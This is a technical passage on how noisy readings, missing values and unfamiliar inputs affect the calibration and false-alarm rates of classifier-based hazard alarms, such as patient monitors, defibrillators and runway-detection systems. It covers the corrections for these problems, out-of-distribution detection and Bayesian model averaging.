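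The correction cannot restore the information that the noise removed. To catch 84% of hazards again, the monitor would have to sound at 2.59, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis* (Bench, 2026) reports a similar loss with optical pulse signals of the kind that smartwatches record. The task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a network trained on cleaner signals. At a fixed detection rate of 80%, added noise raised the false-alarm rate from 28% to 42%. Removing noise from the signals with a second network lowered it to 36%. Cleaning a signal can't add information about the patient, so at least those 6 percentage points of the increase came from the first network's poor handling of noise.

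### Averaging over the possible true inputs

The correct probability at a reading *z* is

p(hazard | *z*) = ∫ p(hazard | *x*) p(*x* | *z*) d*x*

The probability of hazard given a noisy reading *z* is an average of the probabilities of hazard at every true value *x* that could have produced the reading, weighted by p(*x* | *z*). This weight is proportional to p(*z* | *x*) × p(*x*), which is how readily *x* produces the reading multiplied by how common *x* is. Ahmad and Tresp derived this for neural networks in the early 1990s in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, assuming that the noise depends only on the true value and not on the case's category.

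For normal distributions, *DnNP* (2026) gives a formula for the distribution of the true value behind a reading. This distribution is centred on an average of the population mean and the reading, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. In the example both variances are 1, so a harmless patient with a reading of 3 probably has a true value near 1.5, and a hazardous patient one near 3.5. Because harmless patients are much more common, most of the weight lies near 1.5, where the clean probability is only about 0.001. The rest lies near 3.5, where it is 0.80. Averaging the clean probability with these weights gives 0.07.

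The correction depends on how common each true value is, as well as on the size of the noise. Someone who ignored how common the values are would assume that the true values behind a reading of 3 are spread evenly around 3. The average would then be about 0.45, which is further from 0.07 than the uncorrected 0.36.

Ahmad and Tresp tested both parts of the calculation on a program that recognised seven hand gestures from ten numbers for fingertip positions. They deleted some of the numbers or added noise to them. Networks did poorly if they averaged over possible inputs without weighting them by how common they were. The network that used the weights ranked the right gesture among its top two 90% of the time when half the numbers were missing, and it did best when many numbers were noisy. On clean test inputs it had the lowest accuracy of the three networks (91.4%, against 92% and 93.3%),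 so a developer who chose by clean accuracy would have rejected it.

Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier show in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data* that a model can treat the noisy reading as the true value if its output is nearly linear over the range of the noise and the true values in that range are about equally common. Upward and downward errors then cancel. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), the standard formula for propagating measurement error through a model also requires the output to be nearly linear. Alarm classifiers often fail this condition near their thresholds. In the example, the clean probability rises from 0.01 at a value of 2 to 0.97 at 4, and both values are only one standard deviation of noise from 3.

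Averaging over models does not correct for input noise. Field and Darling list measurement error among the sources of uncertainty in a classifier's output, but each of their retrained models would use the same reading as input, with no allowance for error. With enough clean training data, all the models would give a probability of about 0.36 at a reading of 3. Their average would therefore also be about 0.36, with almost no spread among the models, and the monitor would still raise the false alarms.

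### When noise calls for more alarms

Noise moves the correct probability closer to the base rate. In the example, a reading of 2 is equally common among hazards and harmless cases, so it leaves the probability at the base rate of 1% with or without noise. A noisy reading above 2 is weaker evidence of hazard than a clean one, and a noisy reading below 2 is weaker evidence of safety. A rule that takes noise into account therefore raises fewer alarms when the threshold is above the base rate and more when it is below.

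Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the probability threshold for an alarm at 0.001. The monitor should then sound at a reading of 1.42 if readings are clean and 0.84 if they are noisy. With noisy readings, lowering the alarm point from 1.42 to 0.84 raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 28% but cuts misses from 34 to 13 per 1,000 hazards. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 999, the total harm over 100,000 cases falls from about 49,700 to 40,100, despite more than 11,000 extra false alarms. When a miss is this much worse than a false alarm, making the alarm less sensitive because the sensor is noisy would be a mistake.

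Noise pulls the correct probabilities towards the base rate overall, but not at every reading. The correct probability for a noisy reading is an average of the probabilities for the clean readings that could have produced it, so these probabilities vary less from case to case, and their mean is still the base rate. But a value could be quite safe while values just beside it are dangerous. Noise would then raise the probability of danger at that reading, possibly above the base rate.

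Noise from real sensors can also make hazards look harmless. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, tested two detectors on 260,000 simulated wrist-sensor signals, each 25 seconds long. The first was a neural network that used the raw signal. When the device shifted on the wrist for 12 seconds, its detection rate fell from 92% to 40%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 14% to 17%. The second used measures of how irregular the pulse was. With 12 seconds of poor skin contact, its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 27% and its detection rate fell from 94% to 81%. Its false alarms probably increased because a broken signal makes a regular pulse look irregular, which this detector treats as a sign of atrial fibrillation.

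Lowering a classifier's alarm threshold can leave more harmless cases close to it. *An engineering-informed voting ensemble framework for rapid seismic risk screening* describes a classifier that flags a concrete building as unsafe at a score of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Random errors of 10% in the inputs moved borderline buildings into the unsafe class and increased false positives. The classifier caught a slightly larger share of unsafe buildings with 10% errors than with 5% errors (90.1% against 88.0%), so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the increase in false positives.

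### Training on noisy readings

The integral is unnecessary if the classifier learns from readings as noisy as those it will receive. Tresp and colleagues show that a network trained on noisy inputs and actual outcomes approximates the correct average directly. With enough data, it would learn that a reading of 3 comes from a hazard with probability 0.07. The false alarms in the example come from a mismatch between the noise in training and the noise in use.

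Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated this mismatch for medical risk models in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They measured it with the calibration slope, the factor by which the logarithm of a model's odds must be multiplied to match what happens. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. In the example above, the slope is 0.5 because noise halves the exponent. For models with one input, the median slope was between 0.25 and 0.43 when readings were noisier in use than in training. The slope was 1 when the noise was the same in both.

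Switching to better sensors can also make a model's predictions less reliable if it was trained on noisier readings. In this simulation, models given cleaner readings in use than in training ranked patients better. However, the slope rose to between 2.2 and 3.2, which means their probabilities were too close to the average. In the example, a monitor that had learned from noisy readings to sound at 4 would still sound at 4 after the hospital bought a perfect sensor. It would catch 50% of hazards when it could catch 84%.

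A classifier trained without noise can misclassify most noisy inputs. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) tested a network trained on noise-free synthetic signals to identify disturbances in an electricity supply. When the noise had a tenth of the signal's power, the network's accuracy was 12.4%.

Training a classifier on noisy signals can help limit false alarms. A public defibrillator must decide whether a heart rhythm needs a shock, but chest compressions distort the signal, so rescuers normally have to stop while the device analyses it. Filtering does not solve this problem because the distortion shares frequencies with the most important shockable rhythm. In *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026) trained networks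 on heart signals mixed with recorded compression noise and tested them on signals from 464 other people. When the noise was as strong as the heart signal, the system wrongly advised a shock for less than 1% of normal rhythms and about 4% of other rhythms that need no shock. These results met the American Heart Association's standards for the rhythms the researchers could assess, but the system no longer met them when the noise had twice the power of the signal.

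In earlier work, members of the same group reconstructed a clean signal and then classified it. The reconstructed signal sometimes showed organised-looking waves when the heart had no electrical activity, which led to false alarms. A cleaned signal is still a single guess at the true input, so a classifier that treats it as exact makes the same mistake as one that treats the noisy signal as exact.

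Training on noisy data is not enough for models that predict a quantity, such as a pollution level, with a fixed error range. Uncertainty about the input should widen that range wherever the prediction changes with the input, and *DnNP* proves that no choice of central prediction can make up for a range that is too narrow. On data from real air-quality sensors, a model that averaged over possible true inputs reduced the typical error by up to 30% compared with standard models of the same type. A yes/no classifier doesn't have this problem, because its probability alone determines the predictive distribution.

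Noise that changes from case to case is harder to handle. Tresp and colleagues point out that training a separate network for every combination of noisy inputs would need far too much data. They recommend one model of the true inputs, with the noise of each case added to it. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) takes this approach, treating the true inputs as unknowns, but approximates the answer because the exact calculation is intractable.

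A simpler option is to give the classifier a measure of signal quality as an extra input. Sološenko and colleagues tested an irregularity detector that had this input and a neural network that did not. They discarded the signals for which a detector gave no single answer, which removed 36–64% of the irregularity detector's false positives but only 6–12% of the network's. The quality measure may have helped, but the two detectors also differed in other ways. The irregularity detector gave no single answer for 26–34% of signals with 12 seconds of noise, compared with 4–6% for the network, so discarding those signals could remove many more of its false positives.

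### Missing values

A missing value is the extreme case of noise, as Ahmad and Tresp note, because it gives no information about the true value. The classifier should average its predictions over all the values the missing input could have, weighted by their probability given the other inputs. The example has only one input, so if it is missing, the correct probability is the base rate of 0.01.

Many systems replace a missing reading with the average value instead. Here the average is 0.04, and the clean classifier gives a patient with that value a probability of about 0.000004, which is 2,500 times too low. With a threshold of 0.001, a nurse should check a patient whose reading is missing, but this monitor would not sound an alarm. Filling in averages can also harm training. Tresp and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices from two inputs, one of which was missing from some records.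 Replacing the missing values with the average gave worse predictions than leaving those records out.

Averaging over the possible values of a missing input is correct only if the fact that it is missing carries no information about the hazard. In a hospital it often does carry information, since doctors may order a blood test because a patient looks ill. A classifier can learn this pattern, but the pattern won't hold on a ward that tests everyone. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) recommends handling missing data in validation the same way as in practice.

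### Repeated checks of one patient

Monitors check the same patient many times, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate per check is *a* and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

A monitor that checks every 15 minutes makes 96 checks a day. With clean readings and an alarm at 3, a patient whose condition is harmless would have a 12% chance of a false alarm each day. With noisy readings the chance is 81%, and raising the alarm point to 4 reduces it to 20%.

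Real checks are not independent, because a patient's condition at noon is similar to their condition at 12:15. Suppose the true value stays the same all day and only the sensor error changes. With exact readings, 0.13% of harmless patients would trigger a false alarm during the day, since every check would give the same result. With noisy readings and an alarm threshold of 3, about 32% would. In nearly all of these patients, the largest of the day's 96 random errors would cause the alarm.

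Repeated readings can also solve the problem if the monitor combines them. Averaging four readings with independent errors divides the noise variance by four. The alarm point for a threshold of 0.36 is then 3.25, the detection rate rises from 50% to 75%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.23% to 0.18%. However, the monitor has to wait for four readings.

A Kalman filter makes better use of readings when the true value is changing. It predicts the next value from earlier readings, then combines the prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The alarm rule in *React or Predict?* (2026) uses the filter's estimate and its variance instead of the raw reading. The alarm sounds when the probability that the value is on the safe side of the limit, now or at a future step, falls below a chosen level.

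*A Unified Analysis for Dynamic Programming Track-Before-Detect Algorithms* (2025) examines the same idea for finding a faint moving target in a series of noisy measurements. As the number of combined measurements increases, the upper limits on the probabilities of a false positive and a miss fall exponentially. However, the region around the target where these limits do not apply grows in proportion to the number of measurements, so combining more of them gives stronger evidence that a target exists than of its exact location.

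Hospital monitors often use a cruder method and sound only after the reading has been beyond the limit for a set time. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) simulated this for blood-oxygen alarms in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, using second-by-second readings from 962 patient records. With a limit of 90% and a delay of 15 seconds, 70.7% of the alarms were for dips that ended within a minute. A limit of 88% with a delay of 25 seconds produced 62% fewer alarms. The researchers did not know which alarms were real, and they warn that looser settings could delay the response to a real emergency.

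Longer averaging doesn't always reduce alarms. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* estimated how many alarms 20 infants with chronic lung disease would set off at home. With an oxygen saturation limit of 90% and no delay, the median was 23.1 alarms in eight hours, and averaging over 16 seconds instead of 8 made no significant difference. This may be because a kicking foot disturbs many readings in a row, so their errors don't cancel. Some of the drops may also have been real. A limit of 80% with a 15-second delay brought the median below one alarm, but that setting would also ignore real drops to 81%.

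A second check works better when its errors have a different source from those of the first. Lim and colleagues describe a commercial defibrillator that analyses the heart rhythm during compressions and, if it finds a shockable rhythm, pauses them to check a cleaner signal. It pauses compressions in 27.7% of analyses, so the rescuer can usually continue.

### Measuring the noise

All these corrections depend on knowing how noisy the readings are. *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) states that analysts need data linking the noisy measurement to the true one, or else must make assumptions. *mecor* (2021), which describes a software package for such corrections, lists four kinds of study that can provide the data. The most direct is an internal validation study, in which researchers also measure the true value in a subset of the same patients. Another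 kind takes repeated readings. If the errors in two readings of the same patient are independent, the noise variance is half the variance of the difference between the readings. But repeated readings cannot reveal an error they share, such as that of a sensor that always reads two points too high.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations*, about 66% of readings from a typical blood-oxygen sensor fall within 2 or 3 points of the value from a blood sample, and about 95% fall within 4 to 6 points. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the sensor will read below 90% about 16% of the time for a patient whose true level is 93%, or about 7% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. Manufacturers test accuracy on healthy volunteers, so the errors could well be larger for a sick patient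 who is moving about.

*Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* points out that the noise level in real hospital records may be unknowable, so the study had to add artificial errors to a data set that it treated as correct. More noise reduced accuracy in every type of model tested.

A developer can still test a plausible range of noise levels before installing a system. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) sets out a seven-step procedure for this. The example model predicts diabetes partly from body mass index. Staff measured height and weight for the validation data, but in practice patients would report their own. The procedure is to search the literature for how far self-reports differ from measurements, simulate differences of that size, and measure how much the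 predictions worsen. An alarm developer could do the same with sensor noise and count the extra false alarms at the intended threshold.

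## What classifiers do with unfamiliar inputs

A noisy reading still comes from the kind of patient the monitor learned from, so engineers can correct for the noise if they know its size. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data. It might come from a patient with a disease that nobody in the training records had, or from a thermometer switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Correcting for noise doesn't help here, because the classifier has had no examples to learn the right probability from.

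Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs fit the training examples. Many functions can fit those examples equally well but disagree on other inputs, so the output for an unfamiliar input depends mostly on the type of classifier and how its developers trained it. Calibration tests rarely expose this problem because nearly all their cases are familiar.

### Confidence far from the training data

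A ReLU network is a common type of neural network whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. It divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this structure can make the network highly confident on extreme inputs.

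Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a straight path. The regions are convex, so the path cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two fastest-growing scores have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the network's confidence in one category approaches 1.

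A small network with one input *x* shows the steps. Suppose its scores are

hazard score = 0.5*x* + 2 × max(0, *x* − 1)

harmless score = 3

The log-odds of hazard are the difference between the scores, which is 0.5*x* − 3 when *x* is below 1 and 2.5*x* − 5 when *x* is above 1.

| Input *x* | Score difference | Probability of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −13 | 0.000002 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
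| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.99995 |

If every training patient had a value between −2 and 3, the first and last rows come only from extending the two lines beyond that range. At 6 the monitor would sound with near certainty, and at −20 it would stay silent with even greater certainty. The theorem does not determine which category gets the highest probability, so extrapolation can cause confident misses as well as confident false alarms.

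A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the probability at *x* = 6 to 0.993, but the probability still approaches 1 as *x* increases. Refusing to decide when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high in these cases.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely, but the pixels of an image have a minimum and a maximum brightness. It also gives no general distance at which confidence becomes extreme. Hein and colleagues measured this distance by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%, so overconfidence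 can occur even where the theorem does not apply.

Confidence was less extreme on unfamiliar images that had not been scaled up. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photos from the same collection, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to all categories on noise images and the worst variations of them they could find. Its confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on familiar photos. But its confidence stayed at 0.76 on photos of other kinds of objects, and scaling up the input could still raise it to 0.999.

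Other types of classifier can behave differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all categories when an input is far from those examples.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on artificial data with two features and two categories. Most of the training points lay within a distance of 30 from the centre, and the test points lay at distances of about 100 and 700 to 1,000. Ensembles of ReLU networks gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 there, usually with a spread near zero, because all the networks extrapolated in the same way. A Gaussian process, a method that relies on similarity to the training points, gave probabilities near 0.5 with a large spread. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on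 familiar data, so a calibration test would not have separated them. (Some Bayesian forms of averaging do limit the confidence of ReLU networks.)

An extreme probability can be right. In one of the two main data sets, the networks' probabilities in the outer part of the data almost matched the true ones. However, the match was mostly luck, because the networks were trained on very few examples from that part.

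### Drift towards a constant guess

Other experiments suggest that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight high-dimensional image and text data sets. They found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to move towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that gives the lowest average training error when used for every input. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, this guess is the share of each category in the training data.

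Researchers trained neural networks on one set of inputs each and tested them on increasingly different ones, such as photos with added noise, sketches instead of photos, or product reviews by other people. To measure how different a test set was, they trained a simple second classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. As the score rose, the main network's predictions moved closer to the best constant guess. This happened across several kinds of network and three ways of measuring training error.

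Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds constants. Training makes the weights respond strongly to the patterns in familiar inputs. According to the researchers, an unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants increasingly determine the output. When they removed the signal at a late layer, the constants alone produced an output close to the best constant guess. They also proved that a version of this shrinking occurs in simplified networks.

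This doesn't contradict the theorem on ReLU networks. Kang and colleagues mostly changed an input's pattern, while Hein and colleagues increased its size without limit, which eventually makes even a weak signal large. The CIFAR-10 network's behavior is consistent with a partial drift toward a constant guess. Its confidence was lower on house numbers than on familiar photos, but at 0.80 it was still far above the 0.10 that a constant guess would give with ten equally common categories.

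Kang and colleagues report exceptions to the drift toward a constant guess. Images altered on purpose to fool a network moved its predictions away from that guess. Adding speckled noise to photos had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photos produced the usual drift. The researchers say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

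These measurements also have weaknesses. The unfamiliarity score can be high even when the test inputs are all of one type that was common in training, which the network should handle well. For the product reviews, the unfamiliar set included only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice probably exaggerated the drift in that data set.

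### Which mistake an alarm makes

A faulty sensor that sends huge values can cause the kind of extrapolation that Hein and colleagues describe, which can set off a confident false alarm or suppress a real one. Checking whether each reading lies within the range of the training data would catch many of these cases, but it would miss unusual combinations of values that are each within that range.

If predictions drift to the constant guess instead, the outcome depends on the share of hazards in the training data and on the alarm threshold. With a share of 1% and a threshold of 0.20, a monitor whose output has drifted all the way will be silent for every unfamiliar patient, including those in danger. If the developers trained it on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases, as in some sepsis studies, and did not correct the probabilities afterwards, the output will drift to 0.50 and every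 unfamiliar patient will trigger an alarm. The same will happen with a training share of 1% if the threshold is 0.001.

The constant guess is the right probability only if hazards are as common among unfamiliar cases as in the training data. A hospital can't assume this, since patients with unusual readings may well be sicker than average.

Developers can use the drift towards a constant guess to encourage caution. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and declining to answer scored 0. One network learned to predict the points for each action. With ten equally common categories, its best constant guess of the points for any particular answer is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 points for declining, so the network declines as its predictions approach that guess. It declined more often as the inputs became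 less familiar, while an ordinary classifier that always chose its most probable label almost never declined and earned far fewer points on unfamiliar inputs.

This comparison overstates the first network's advantage. Under the expected-cost rule, a classifier should answer only when its top probability exceeds 0.80, the point above which an answer is worth more than 0. A classifier whose confidence had drifted to 0.10 would therefore also decline. The ordinary classifier failed at least partly because it acted on its label instead of its probability.

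### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

An unfamiliar input raises three questions: whether it is unlike the training data, whether the classifier's prediction is likely to be wrong, and whether a hazard is likely. The answers can differ, as these hypothetical patients show.

| Patient | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong prediction? | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, wearing a new type of sensor, no alarm | yes | no | no |
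| Healthy, with ordinary readings, alarm sounds | no | yes | no |
| Developing sepsis, with ordinary readings, no alarm | no | yes | yes |
| Critically ill with a rare disease, alarm sounds | yes | no | yes |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should look for wrong predictions, and that unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of familiar ones.

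A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs can also reject many correct predictions. One of the classifiers studied by Guérin and colleagues was right on 93.7% of ordinary photos and 80.4% of photos at twice the brightness. Given equal numbers of both, a perfect detector of brightened photos would catch about 76% of the classifier's errors, but about 80% of the predictions it rejected would be correct. Guérin and colleagues point out that whether the brightened photos count as unfamiliar is a matter of choice.

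In tests with new categories, every prediction on an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, because the classifier has no correct label to choose. A hazard alarm can be right about a patient with an unknown disease, because the patient is still either in danger or not. These tests may therefore overstate how closely unfamiliarity is associated with errors in an alarm system.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

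Engineers can build these checks as separate monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three for an aircraft landing network that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checks operating limits, using the aircraft's position and angle to confirm that it is on a normal approach. The second compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network after it has processed the image. An image can resemble the training data and still fall outside the operating limits. Only 64% of the images in the original training set showed a normal approach, so the researchers removed the rest before training.

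An image can look valid and still lead the network to a confident but wrong prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) therefore proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that normally support it are absent.

### False alarms from the detector itself

A detector of unfamiliar inputs has its own threshold and false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags the other 5%. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector flags 40% of them. It will flag 400 unfamiliar inputs and 4,950 familiar ones, so only about 7.5% of its flags will be correct.

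Flagging unfamiliar inputs works even worse as a hazard alarm. If hazards occur in 1% of familiar and unfamiliar cases alike, about 1% of the flagged cases will be hazardous, no better than choosing cases at random. If hazards occur in 10% of unfamiliar cases and still 1% of familiar ones, only 1.7% of the flagged cases will be hazardous. A flag is a better reason to check the case again than to sound an alarm, unless the hazard is itself something unfamiliar, such as a strange object on the road.

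Combining several checks increases the share of ordinary inputs that are wrongly rejected. Dario and colleagues' image monitor rejects an image if any of four properties is extreme. If each check independently rejected 1% of ordinary images, 3.9% would fail at least one. Dario and colleagues call the share of safe situations that a monitor wrongly rejects its "availability cost", and report it separately from the dangerous situations that the monitor catches or misses.

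### Criticism of out-of-distribution detection

The 40% in the example is realistic for a hard test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Detectors that relied on the networks' confidence wrongly accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

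Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules cannot fully solve this problem. A confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which known category to choose, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Patient A, with a risk of 0.30 and almost no disagreement between models, is ambiguous but could be familiar. ImageNet photos that show several objects can be ambiguous in the same way. The detectors ranked an unfamiliar photo as more suspicious than one of these ambiguous photos only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

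Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. They fail when the classifier never learned the features that would distinguish the unfamiliar input from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because it had not been trained to tell them apart. A distance-based detector ranked a dog image as less familiar than an image from the known categories only 53.7% of the time.

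Their objection extends to model uncertainty. With enough familiar data, the plausible models converge and the spread between their predictions disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In a test with three categories, more training data made this spread less useful for finding unfamiliar images. The argument is strongest when the data determine all of a model's parameters. A more flexible model can stay uncertain where it has no data, as the Gaussian process did in the test by Grefsrud and colleagues.

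Estimating how common each input is also doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar readings follow N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2,1). Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar cases, so a detector of rare readings treats them the same. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less common. A detector can use this difference only if it has some information about the unfamiliar cases.

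Developers can train a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs by giving it examples of them, but the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. In a separate test, training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar photos by more than 10%. Such training might therefore make a monitor perform worse in fog.

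Some of the apparent failures come from the tests. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the detectors could not distinguish a category of striped textures from ImageNet photos. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that ImageNet already contains stripes, such as those on zebras, so it is unclear whether these images should count as unfamiliar. On two collections of more specialised images, however, most of the mistakes it examined were real confusions between similar-looking things.

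Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a more serious testing error. A detector for unfamiliar documents had scored 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on them. Removing memos from the training data raised the score to 0.911, but the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained. With scientific documents as the unfamiliar type, the best detector scored 0.86, while a classifier that had seen labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar documents scored 0.96. The network therefore contained information that a detector trained only on familiar documents could not fully use.

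How well a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs can depend heavily on how unfamiliar they are. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), one detector wrongly accepted only 1% of images from outside the field it was built for, but 81% of images from new categories within that field. A hospital could reasonably use such a detector to detect the wrong type of scan, but not a new disease on the right type.

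Published rankings are also an uncertain guide to choosing a detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 networks and found that the pairing of network and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance. Top-ranked detectors usually remained reliable on networks with standard training, but more elaborate training could make the detectors worse even when it improved the network's accuracy. Guérin and colleagues found that the ranking also changed when they scored detectors on catching the classifier's errors instead of detecting unfamiliar images. A developer would need to test the detector with the classifier it will monitor, and count the errors it catches and the correct predictions it rejects.

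## Averaging over models: how the probability changes and when the decision does

MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should average its output over all plausible parameter values instead of using only the most probable ones:

p(hazard | *x*) = ∫ p(hazard | *x*, θ) p(θ | training data) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the weight p(θ | training data), the posterior distribution, is the probability of each set of parameter values given the data. This correction averages over models with the input fixed, whereas the correction for noisy readings averaged over possible inputs to a single model. MacKay called the effect "moderation" because the average is less extreme than the most probable model's output, and reported that it improved performance.

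### A formula for the averaged probability

Suppose the most probable model gives a patient log-odds of *a*, and the log-odds from all the plausible models follow a normal distribution around *a* with variance *s*². The plug-in probability is sigmoid(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). The averaged probability is approximately

sigmoid(κ*a*), where κ = 1/√(1 + π*s*²/8)

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives this by replacing the sigmoid with a similar curve that is easier to average. The substitute is Φ(λ*a*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. At *a* = 0, the sigmoid's slope is 1/4 and the substitute's is λ/√(2π). These are equal when λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63.

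For a single model, Φ(λ*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below λ*a*. If the log-odds also vary, with variance *s*², the difference between that variable and λ times the log-odds has variance 1 + λ²*s*², which equals 1 + π*s*²/8. The average is therefore Φ(λκ*a*), and changing Φ back to the sigmoid gives the formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that this last step is optional, since a computer can evaluate Φ directly, but tends to make the result more accurate.

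When all the models agree, κ is 1 and averaging changes nothing. κ falls to 0.85 when *s*² is 1 and to 0.37 when *s*² is 16. Averaging therefore shrinks a patient's log-odds more when the models disagree more about that patient, unlike the common remedy of dividing every score by the same constant.

### When the alarm changes

Because κ is always positive, averaging can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. MacKay observed that a yes/no decision therefore stays the same when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, since the alarm threshold is then 0.5. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves this for any two-category network to which the κ formula applies.

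At other thresholds the decision can change. In both of these cases *s*² is 16.

| Log-odds *a* | Plug-in probability | Averaged probability | Alarm threshold | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.9 | cancels an alarm |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.01 | adds an alarm |

In the first case, a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and in the second, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

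The second result arises because about a quarter of the plausible models give a risk above 0.10, which would mean real danger for the patient. These models dominate the average, even though half of the plausible models give a risk below 0.007.

If the log-odds are normally distributed, then when the threshold is above 0.5 averaging can only cancel alarms, and when it is below 0.5 averaging can only add them. Most safety-critical alarms have low thresholds because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Averaging in these systems will therefore tend to produce more alarms than using the most probable model, so it may not reduce false alarms.

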